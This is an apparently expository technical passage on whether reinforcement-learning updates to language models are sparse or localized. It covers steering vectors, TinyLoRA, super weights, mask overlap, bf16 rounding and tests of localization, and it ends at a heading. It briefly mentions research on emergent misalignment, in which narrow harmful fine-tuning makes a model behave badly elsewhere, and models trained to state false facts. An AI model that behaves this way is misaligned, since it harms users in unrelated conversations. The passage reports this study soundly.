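One could measure how much an update $\Delta$ changes a matrix's response to each feature direction $d$ that researchers had identified before RL. The length of $\Delta d$ measures this change and stays the same under any rotation of the axes. If it were large for a few features and close to zero for the rest, the update would be sparse in a sense that is relevant to what the model does. The studies of sparse updates have counted weights instead.

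## How can a few small weight changes alter activity throughout the network?

Even if an update is sparse in a justifiable basis, its effects can spread beyond the changed weights. All later layers read the same residual stream, so changing one weight can affect almost every later activation. Whether the effect is large enough to matter depends on how much the many small changes reinforce one another and how later layers process them.

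### Following one change forward

An MLP layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of this matrix multiplies the activation $a_j$ of neuron $j$, and the layer adds the product to entry $i$ of the stream. If training raises the weight by $\delta$, entry $i$ rises by $\delta a_j$, while the other entries stay the same at this layer.

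Each neuron in the next MLP layer has an input weight for entry $i$, so every neuron's input changes a little. Layer normalization spreads the change further, because it divides each entry by a number that depends on all of them. Once this layer adds its output to the stream, practically every entry of the stream is slightly different.

The model applies the same weights at every token position, so the change arises wherever neuron $j$ is active. Attention also carries the difference to other positions, because the heads in later layers use keys and values computed from the altered streams of earlier tokens.

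Finally, small weight changes can affect later activity through the text the model generates. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and processes it as input for the next step. If slightly different scores lead the model to pick a different token, all its later computation depends on different text.

For small changes, a formula covers all of this except the choice of words. If $x$ is the input to the changed matrix, $\Delta$ the update and $h$ a later activation vector, then to first order

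$$\delta h \approx J\,\Delta\,x$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each entry of $h$ changes with each output of the changed matrix. If training changed several matrices, their contributions add up.

The Jacobian has a revealing structure. Treat each later layer as a function $F_k$ that adds its result to the stream, and ignore other token positions. For a changed matrix that writes to the stream just before layers 1 and 2,

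$$J = (I + F_2')(I + F_1') = I + F_1' + F_2' + F_2'F_1'$$

where $F_k'$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ alone and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. The change reaches the end directly, through the first layer, through the second layer, or through both. With 20 later layers, there are about a million such routes.

### How small changes add up

Updating the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix changes 0.024% of its entries, but it shifts output $i$ by $d_i x_i$, where $d_i$ is the change to the diagonal entry and $x_i$ is the corresponding input. Each of the 4,096 outputs therefore changes unless its corresponding input is zero. If the same number of changed weights filled a single row instead, only one output of this matrix would change.

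The diagonal update affects every output, but only slightly. If each diagonal entry changes by 0.000061, the spacing between bf16 values near 0.01, an input of 1 shifts its corresponding output by only 0.000061. For a larger effect, many changed weights have to shift the same output in the same direction.

Consider one output, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with 4,096 inputs that follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1. If the weights are random and typically about 0.01 in size, most of the terms cancel, and the typical output is $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.01 = 0.64$. Now move a fifth of the weights by one bf16 spacing each, up where the input is positive and down where it is negative. The average input has a magnitude of about 0.8, so the output rises by

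$$819 \times 0.000061 \times 0.8 \approx 0.04$$

which is about 6% of its typical size. Each changed weight moved by only about 0.6%.

This calculation assumes that the update suits the particular input. If the same weights moved up or down at random, the typical shift would be $\sqrt{819} \times 0.000061 \approx 0.0017$, or 0.3%. An update that suits one input perfectly would have an equally small effect on an unrelated input.

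Training does tend to produce some alignment. For a single example, the gradient of weight $w_i$ is the gradient of the output times $x_i$, so the signs of the gradients follow the signs of the inputs. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on those signs, and would move each weight in just the way the example assumes. Averaging over thousands of tokens weakens the alignment with any one of them, unless the inputs have something in common. Splitting each input into the average $\bar x$ and a remainder $\tilde x$ gives

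$$\Delta x = \Delta \bar x + \Delta \tilde x$$

The first term is the same for every token, so a weight update can act partly like a fixed vector that the model adds to the stream at every position.

### Training a few numbers

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested how much such fixed vectors, called steering vectors, can do by themselves. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, they froze all the weights of four language models and used RL to train one vector per layer, which the model added to the residual stream at every token. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this comes to about 131,000 trained numbers.

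They trained and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, which gave 16 comparisons with full RL fine-tuning. The steering vectors scored higher in five, the same in one and lower in ten, and the difference was never more than 8 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K with either method. Some of the other gains are weaker evidence of better reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, started at 0.6% on GSM8K, probably because it seldom put its answer in the required form.

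Training a single vector can produce much of the gain from full fine-tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics tests before training, 43.8% after full fine-tuning, and 40.0% with a single vector at layer 14.

They also tracked how the effect of a vector changed through the model. In the next layer, the shift in the stream pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. In later layers, the shifts varied more between tokens, but the similarity stayed above 0.3. These shifts were almost unrelated to the vectors learned for those layers, so the later layers were transforming the change as well as passing it on.

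Image generators respond similarly. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in one such model, steering vectors trained with RL improved results more than full RL did in two runs.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the count much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two largest rank-1 pieces of each original matrix and recombines them:

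$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions of the two pieces, $\Sigma$ holds their sizes, and the $P_i$ are fixed random $2 \times 2$ matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

After RL with 13 such numbers (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, while SFT with 13 numbers reached only 83%. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. The gain from RL was either 15 points or about 3, depending on which baseline is correct.

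On six harder mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore achieved about two thirds of the full gain, although the figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, whose test conditions may have differed.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge, and that training may only have to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. If so, nearly all of the computation behind a correct answer uses the old weights. However, they tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models.

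None of these updates is sparse in the sense of the update mask. Changing one of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers alters practically every entry of every matrix that uses it, though rounding can hide some of the changes. With steering vectors, by contrast, training changes none of the original weights, so comparing them before and after training would show an update sparsity of 100%.

Rank-1 LoRA adapters have also produced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Researchers published a way to induce this in 2025, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a version of their method to re-examine whether the effect is robust.

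That experiment freezes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trains a single rank-1 adapter made of two vectors. Like any rank-1 update, it moves a matrix's output along only one direction but can change every entry of the matrix. The changes can also be large, because the set-up uses a scaling factor of 256.

### Changing a few existing weights

The largest effects of single weights come from removing them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one weight to zero could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its test accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's *The Super Weight*, an overview of the same research, links these weights to unusually large "super activations".

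Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, changed less, falling from 73.3% to 60.5%.

They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, because removing weights had no measurable effect in five other models. But in those five they removed the largest weights, whereas in the models that collapsed they removed weights at positions the 2024 study had identified. The five null results may only show that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical.

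Removing a super weight is also a far larger change than any in a typical RL update. Removal changes the weight by 100%, while a single bf16 step changes it by less than 1%. Super weights show that one weight can affect the whole network, but they don't show that RL updates work this way.

In a second experiment, more relevant to sparse updates, Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions while training only 4,096 weights in its MLP output matrices, about 0.0003% of the model. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2% when they chose the weights at random, but fell to 26.3%, about chance, when they chose the largest weights.

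Updating the randomly chosen weights is the clearest example here of a truly sparse update that improves a model. The gain is modest, and the changes may not have been small, since the learning rate was 0.0001, about 30 times the 0.000003 common in RL. Still, because the researchers picked the weights at random, there is no reason to think that the ability to answer science questions is located in them.

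| What the researchers changed | Numbers trained or removed | Is the weight update sparse? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | one vector per layer, or one in total | no original weight changes |
| TinyLoRA | as few as 13 | no, it spreads over whole matrices |
| Rank-1 adapter | two vectors | no, it spreads over one matrix |
| Removal of super weights | one or a few | yes, but each change is large |
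| Training of random weights | 4,096 | yes |

### Activations before and after fine-tuning

Instead of counting weights, one can run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching false facts about baking or encouraging risky investments. They used 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference in the residual stream halfway through the model:

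$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big)$$

The activation differences reflected what the models had learned. When Minder and colleagues found the 20 words each difference most resembled, 20% to 80% of those words related to the training topic, depending on the kind of model. One model had a preference for cats, and adding its difference to its activations made it mention cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

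They then asked an AI agent to work out the purpose of each model's training. Given these results and allowed five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Fine-tuning can alter activations on text where the new behaviour has no use. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a model can predict narrow training data better if its activations always represent the topic. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with those of the original model. Predictions got worse on the training data, as expected, but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models.

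The result may not apply to typical RL updates. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly reduced the traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. The study also didn't measure how sparse the weight updates were.

A widespread change in activations doesn't prove that the new function is spread out either. The vector $\bar\delta_j$ has thousands of nonzero entries, but it is a single direction, and exchanging the activations along that direction removed part of what the model had learned. A single attention head could produce such a change by writing one new vector to the residual stream. All later layers would receive that vector, even if the head alone implemented the new function.

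In Sinii and colleagues' single-layer steering experiments, a vector at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model shifted the whole residual stream, but most of its benefit came through the final layer's MLP. The rest came through one attention head's value matrix, and the attention patterns hardly mattered. In the Llama model, they found no single head that explained the remaining gain.

Many changes in activations may have no effect. Minder and colleagues chose not to use random directions as a baseline for their replacement test because such directions might have little effect on later layers. Counting changed activations can therefore mislead, much as counting changed weights can, and a researcher would have to intervene on the activations to find out which changes matter.

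### How later layers can damp a change

Normalization is one reason why a change may fade. If the stream $r$ changes by a small vector $\delta r$, the output of RMSNorm, leaving aside the learned gains, changes by about

$$\frac{1}{\text{rms}(r)}\left(\delta r - \frac{r \cdot \delta r}{r \cdot r}\, r\right)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the change that points along the stream, so a change that made every entry 10% larger would disappear. Dividing by $\text{rms}(r)$, the typical size of the stream's entries, shrinks what remains if the stream is large. The same change has a tenth of the effect on the next layer when the typical entry is 10 as it does when the typical entry is 1.

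Steering vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how strong such damping can be. The model averaged 35.5% on the six tests with a vector at layer 22 and 38.2% with one at layer 25, but only about 21% with one at layer 23 or 24. Sinii and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the normalization at the entrance to layer 25.

Nonlinear functions can stop a change too. If $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron with an input of −2 outputs zero both before and after a small change to that input. A change in the model's final scores doesn't affect the text if the model still picks the same token.

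### Few changed words, different answers

RL may change a model's choice of words at only a few points in an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with the RL methods SimpleRL and DAPO. It measured how much each version's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's when both were given the same partial answers.

Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

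$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac12 \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac12 \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of token probabilities is zero if the sets are identical and about 0.69 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. For a choice between two tokens, the divergence is about 0.01 if the probability of the first falls from 90% to 80%, and about 0.10 if that probability falls from 90% to 50%.

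The divergence from the original model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. An SFT version of the same model differed from the original at many more positions. Where the RL models did differ, their top-ranked word was usually one that was already likely under the original model. It was among the original model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

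The few differences had a large effect on the answers. The original model solved about 8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the SimpleRL model solved about 25%. The researchers let the original model write the answers but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, fewer than 4%, raised the original model's score to the SimpleRL model's level. Matching the stronger DAPO model took about 280 tokens. Inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers lowered the SimpleRL model's score to about 8%.

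Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, looked for a more precise way to find the decisive tokens. For each token that the original model proposed, they computed

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}} - \log \pi_{\text{base}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give it. A strongly negative value means that RL has made the token much less likely. A longer version of the paper, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that replacing such tokens matched the RL model's accuracy after about 10% of the tokens had changed. Selecting tokens by the size of the divergence required more replacements, and replacing tokens at random worked much less well.

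This sparsity concerns positions in a text, so it isn't evidence for a small subnetwork. The replacement tokens came from the RL model with all its weights, changed and unchanged, and the experiments don't show which weights were responsible for the effect. They do show that a model's activations can change throughout the network while its probabilities for most tokens stay nearly the same.

Generating text also amplifies small effects. Suppose two models differ noticeably at 20 points in a 1,000-token answer, and have a 10% chance of picking different words at each one. The chance that they agree at all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. After the first disagreement, the models are processing different texts, so even identical weights would produce different activations.

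In an extreme example from the steering experiments, a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed about half the gap to full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and, without changing any weights, added "To" to the end of each prompt. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

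## Why do different training tasks change many of the same weights?

Training runs that start from the same model change many of the same weights, even when the tasks have little in common. A weight's presence in the update mask is therefore poor evidence of what the model learned. If the mask showed where a model stores a new skill, training on mathematics and training on politeness should produce clearly different masks.

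### How much the masks overlap

In their 2025 paper on subnetworks, Mukherjee and colleagues counted the weights that two runs had both changed, then divided that count by the size of each run's mask, the set of weights it had changed. The two values can differ because the masks can differ in size. If one run changes 100 weights, another changes 40, and 30 are in both masks, the overlap is 30% of the first mask and 75% of the second. Each value also has its own chance level. If the second run changed 15% of the model's weights at random, it would cover about 15% of the first mask.

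| What differed between the runs | Share of first mask also in second (chance) | Share of second mask also in first (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The most relevant comparison is in the second row, where both runs applied DPO to the same 8-billion-weight model, but one used general preference data and the other used right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics run changed only 14.6% of the weights, and 67.1% of those also changed in the preference run. Two preference runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, so changing the task seems to reduce the overlap no more than changing the seed does. The comparison is a little unfair because the few weights that changed in the mathematics run are probably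 the ones that change most easily, and other runs are likely to change those too.

Zhu and colleagues used a single number, the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. In the example with masks of 100 and 40 weights, it is 30/110, or about 0.27. They compared five RL models that developers had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In one transformer block, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

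For two masks of equal size, the shared fraction of each is $2J/(1+J)$, so about 71% to 75% of each mask was common to both runs. Random masks would have shared 54% to 64%, because these runs changed more than half of the block's weights. The runs are also less independent than Zhu and colleagues suggest by calling the training data disjoint. Two of the five models are versions of NV-ProRL, whose training mixture includes mathematics and code, the subjects of the other three.

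*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes five 400-step RL runs from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base, one each on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and agent tasks with tools. Each run changed about 30% of the weights. In layer 17, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.45 to 0.48 for all ten pairs of runs, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. In each pair, roughly 62% to 65% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other.

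Which tasks help each other could not be predicted from the mask overlaps. The overlap between mathematics and code was within 0.01 of the overlap between mathematics and tool use, but the skills did not transfer equally. Training on mathematics raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from 42.7% to 58.5% and left the score on a tool-use test at about 50%. Training on agent tasks raised the tool-use score to 59.1%.

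### Same places, different changes

Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. Suppose one update to four weights is (0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01) and another is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01). Both updates change all four weights, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, but their cosine similarity is zero.

Real RL updates seem closer to this example than the masks suggest. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001 between RL updates for different tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* reports a modest positive similarity, but only for the weights that both runs changed. Its comparison also compressed each update to 256 numbers, which typically adds an error of about 0.06 to a single cosine. Still, the mathematics, code and science updates resembled each other more than they resembled the other two updates. This pattern matches the transfer between those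 tasks better than the masks do, so the values of the changes may carry information about the task that their positions lack.

One can also compare the directions in which updates act. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) takes the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measures how much the spaces they span overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model with half a billion weights, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 0.28. A DPO run and a "swapped" run, in which the preferred and rejected answers were apparently exchanged, scored 0.27. Random directions would score about 0.04.

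That result would be expected if reversing the preferences simply reversed every change, because the update would then act along exactly the same directions with the opposite sign. By this measure, a run that taught courtesy and a run that taught rudeness could look like two runs of the same experiment, which is a reason for caution when inferring functions from locations. The training data did affect the directions in other cases. In a model with 360 million weights, runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13, while runs that differed only in seed scored 0.34 to 0.51.

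### The stripes

Zhu and colleagues mapped the share of the five runs in which each weight changed. The bright bands, or stripes, in their maps mark weights that most of the runs changed. These bands appear within individual heads as well as between them, and the pattern at right angles to them is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues also found stripes in RL versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

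The stripes stay in place during training, but the set of changed weights keeps growing. *PRISM* reports that about 1.5% of the weights had moved by more than 1% at step 20 of its RL runs, and 5% to 6% had done so by step 960. So it is better to think of RL as more likely to change some weights than others, rather than as switching on a fixed subnetwork.

### The account based on pretrained structure

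Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns with their Three-Gate Theory. In this theory, each RL step can change the model's answer probabilities only slightly. The pretrained model's structure steers the resulting weight changes away from its largest singular directions, and bf16 rounding hides many of the remaining changes. They attribute the overlap between runs from the same model to this shared structure.

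They prove the limit on each step under certain assumptions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a step changes the answer probabilities by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the size of the weight change is at most about

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on the Fisher information along the directions in which the update moves. The proof assumes a small step that fits a slightly improved set of answer probabilities as well as possible. An Adam step is at best an approximation to that.

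The bound is also loose when $\mu$ is small. If $K$ is 0.0001, the weight change can be at most 0.014 when $\mu$ is 1, but up to 14 when $\mu$ is one millionth. Zhang and colleagues argued that many weights have very little Fisher information, so the looser bound may be more realistic. A limit on each step also doesn't prevent a large total change over a long run. Zhu and colleagues found that KL divergence rose steadily during a run without KL regularization.

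For the steering, they rely on standard theorems about small changes to a matrix. No singular value can change by more than the size of the update. The angle $\theta$ by which the top $k$ singular directions rotate satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ are neighbouring singular values. With a gap of 1 between them and an update of size 0.01, the directions can rotate by at most about 0.6 degrees. But this holds for any update of that size, including random noise. The theorems establish that small updates preserve a matrix's main structure, and leave open whether the structure decides where the updates go.

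The measurements fit the account but have a similar weakness. RL left the singular values of the matrices nearly identical and hardly rotated the top directions, while SFT changed both considerably more. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in models trained with RL for web search and software engineering, and in models trained on preferences. However, RL updates are often much smaller than SFT updates, and a smaller update should change the singular values less, whatever its direction. A fairer test, which Zhu and colleagues don't report, would shrink the SFT update to the size of the RL update before comparing them, or shuffle the entries of the RL update to see whether a random update of the same size changes the singular values and top directions more.

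### Principal weights and small weights

A more direct test of steering would measure curvature, which is high in directions where a small change to the weights disrupts the model most. Zhu and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for large reasoning models, so they used "principal weights" as a proxy. These are the positions with the largest entries when a weight matrix is rebuilt from only its largest rank-1 pieces. Earlier research had found that disturbing them badly damages a model's reasoning.

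Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap with the weights RL changed fell further. They conclude that RL avoids high-curvature regions.

Weight size could produce the same result. A position with a large entry in the simplified matrix will often have a large entry in the original too, and large weights rarely change in bf16. Based on the set sizes in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the low-magnitude set contained 48% of the principal weights and 69% of the others (58.6% overall). So principal weights tend to be larger, and excluding the small ones leaves a set that is even less likely to change in bf16. Showing that RL avoids principal weights as such would require comparing principal and other weights of the same size.

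A prediction about LoRA gives the account some independent support. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, starts its low-rank update in a matrix's largest singular directions. Zhu and colleagues expected it to suit RL poorly. They found that it brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often made training collapse sooner at high learning rates. This is evidence that large changes in those directions are risky, but it doesn't show that ordinary RL avoids them.

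### How much overlap would weight size produce?

Every run from the same model starts with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change in bf16. The sizes of the weights are a good predictor of how many will change. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) used weight sizes and the typical size of Adam's steps to predict that 0.3% to 0.7% of the stored weights in Qwen3-1.7B would change at each step, and measured 0.4% to 0.5%. At typical weight sizes, the spacing between representable values is an eighth as wide in fp16 as in bf16. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), switching to fp16 raised the share of weights changed after four steps from 1.16% to 9.21%, almost eightfold.

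A correct count doesn't guarantee the right positions, but a rough calculation suggests how much overlap to expect. Suppose the starting weights follow a bell curve around zero. In each run, every weight moves by a random net amount, also from a bell curve, with the same typical size for all weights and no connection between the runs. A stored value changes if the movement exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. If the runs change shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the weights, the share that both change is

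$$q = p_1 + p_2 - 1 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cos\frac{\pi p_1}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi p_2}{2}\right)$$

and the Jaccard overlap is $q/(p_1+p_2-q)$. If both runs change 30% of the weights, $q$ is 18%, twice the 9% that two random masks would share.

The bell curve is a reasonable assumption for at least one relevant model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which was apparently the starting model for Zhu and colleagues' five runs. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* reports that the model's weights have a median size of 0.025, with quartiles of 0.012 and 0.045. If the weights followed a bell curve with the same median size, the quartiles would be 0.012 and 0.043.

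| Comparison | Jaccard overlap, random masks | Weight size alone (rough calculation) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new seed | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new data | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new seed, data and algorithm | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Zhu and colleagues, five runs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.55–0.60 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, five tasks | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.45–0.48 |

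The values for Mukherjee and colleagues are calculated from their one-sided overlaps. In all five rows, the measured overlap is closer to the level predicted from weight size than to the usual chance level. In the first three rows, it is below that prediction, perhaps because the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 used by Mukherjee and colleagues misses many changes to the smallest weights.

*To Mix or To Merge* also measured the overlap between the mathematics and code masks when counting only weights that had changed by more than 1%. The overlap expected by chance fell from 0.18 to 0.05, but the measured overlap fell only to 0.41, close to the calculated value of 0.42. A rule based on relative change selects small weights, and the same weights are small in both runs.

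This agreement could be partly coincidence, because real weights don't all move by the same typical amount, and *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that weight decay and the direction of an update also affect which changes survive rounding. Still, the agreement shows that an overlap well above the usual chance level doesn't require a special subnetwork.

### Choosing between the explanations

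Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of a consistent and "partially transferrable" subnetwork, which an algorithm that needs little compute, such as DPO, might identify for use in one that needs more. This is plausible because different tasks draw on common abilities, such as keeping track of a long argument, and training might adjust the weights behind those abilities each time. In *To Mix or To Merge*, RL on instruction following raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 56.0% to 67.8%, so some of what a model learns carries over to other tasks. However, the overlap is just as large for pairs of tasks where little carries over, which weakens this explanation.

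A chance baseline matched for weight size would show how much of the overlap remains to be explained after accounting for weight size. One would sort the weights of each matrix into narrow groups by size, shuffle the changed and unchanged marks within each group, and measure the overlap again. If the shuffled masks overlapped as much as the real ones, weight size would be enough to explain the overlap. This test needs only the published weights, yet no study seems to have reported it. Zhu and colleagues and *To Mix or To Merge* used random masks of roughly the right density, and Mukherjee and colleagues also chose positions uniformly.

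If some overlap remained after this correction, one could test the geometric account by checking whether principal weights changed less often than other weights in the same size group. The stripes should also be corrected for weight size, since a row of unusually small weights would appear as a stripe even if training pushed on every row equally. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with rotated layers can't show whether geometry or weight size is responsible, because rotation changes the sizes of the individual weights as well as the directions.

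Training with SGD would be another useful comparison. As *What Should We Freeze?* notes, an SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so a weight's size no longer determines even roughly whether it will change. If the masks still overlapped strongly under SGD after matching for weight size, that would suggest that gradients are concentrated on the same weights across tasks.

Even that would not show whether the shared weights form a reusable subnetwork or just happen to receive large gradients. A reusable subnetwork would also have to be important for several skills. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training a random 1% of the weights matched full RLVR and that the successful sets hardly overlapped, which casts doubt on the idea that any one set is necessary. A particular set could still matter in a model that RL has already trained. Testing this would require changing or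 restoring those weights and measuring each skill separately.

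## What evidence would show that a function is localized?

Comparing two sets of weights can suggest where to look for a function, but only an experiment on the model can show whether the function is there. Researchers have retrained models while letting only some weights change, copied part of an update into the original model, and edited stored facts in different layers. The experiments that seem to give the strongest support for a small subnetwork show where a model can learn a function, but they don't establish where the trained model performs it.

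### Four tests

Call the original weights $\theta^0$ and the whole update $\Delta$. For a candidate set of weights $S$, let $\Delta_S$ be the same update with every change outside $S$ set to zero, and let $b(\theta)$ be the model's score for the behaviour. Four tests bear on whether the update put the behaviour in $S$:

1. Sufficiency: add only $\Delta_S$ to the original model and see how much of the behaviour appears.
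2. Necessity: undo $\Delta_S$ in the trained model and see how much of the behaviour disappears.
3. Specificity: check that the model's other abilities stay the same in both cases.
4. Control: repeat the tests with equally many other weights.

The first two tests give scores that are easy to compare:

$$
s(S) = \frac{b(\theta^0 + \Delta_S) - b(\theta^0)}{b(\theta^0 + \Delta) - b(\theta^0)}
\qquad
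n(S) = \frac{b(\theta^0 + \Delta) - b(\theta^0 + \Delta - \Delta_S)}{b(\theta^0 + \Delta) - b(\theta^0)}
$$

Undoing the changes in $S$ leaves only the changes to the other weights, $R$, so $n(S) = 1 - s(R)$. A necessity test of $S is therefore also a sufficiency test of $R$. The scores $n(S)$ and $s(S)$ would be equal if the effects of different changes added up, but these effects often don't. If either of two changes is enough to make a model say "please", each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Two changes that produce "please" only together are each necessary but not sufficient.

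Both scores are 1 by definition when $S$ contains every changed weight, so the tests are informative only when $S$ contains just some of those weights.

A test of whether a function is localized in a set of updated weights needs a control set, because almost any large set of weight changes will have some effect. A fair control set has the same number of weights in each matrix as the tested set, with similar values before the update and similar changes.

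### Retraining only the weights that changed

The strongest evidence for the subnetwork comes from an experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues froze the weights that had not changed in a full training run and retrained only the rest. The retrained DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained one. The retrained PRIME model solved 72.2% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one.

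The improvements are small enough to be due to chance. The PRIME gain is 12 problems out of 500, and the largest DPO gain, from 21.3 to 24.8, is on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 20. Even without an improvement, freezing most of the weights did no visible harm, so it is enough for training to adjust only the changed weights.

The retraining result is limited evidence that the function is localized in the updated weights. The retrained model still relied on its frozen weights for much of its computation. The mask was chosen after a full training run had already shown which weights would end up different. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't report a run that trained an equal number of random weights, so the result can't show that the choice of weights mattered.

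The paper also argues that the two models have nearly identical weights, since 94.0% of the weights matched in the DPO pair and 90.5% in the PRIME pair. But about 80% of the weights in the PRIME run kept their original values, so the original model, without this training, would also have scored fairly well on this measure.

The 100% match at the looser tolerance of 0.0001 means less if training moved few weights that far. Both runs used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, so a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by 0.0001, or about 40,000 steps if the directions are random. Many weights probably never moved that far, in which case the untrained model would also count as almost identical to the trained one.

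Mukherjee and colleagues report the share of unchanged weights only for tolerances up to 0.00001, so the 100% figure has no baseline. The baseline could be high, since about 24% of the weights in their sparsest model changed by less than even the usual tolerance.

The looser tolerance is still informative for weights above 1/64 (about 0.016), because neighbouring bf16 values there are more than 0.0001 apart, so any mismatch between the stored values would have counted. But the stored value of such a weight changes only after a net move of about 0.00006, which takes about 120 full-sized steps in one direction. There may have been few such changes for the second run to reproduce.

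### Masks chosen before training

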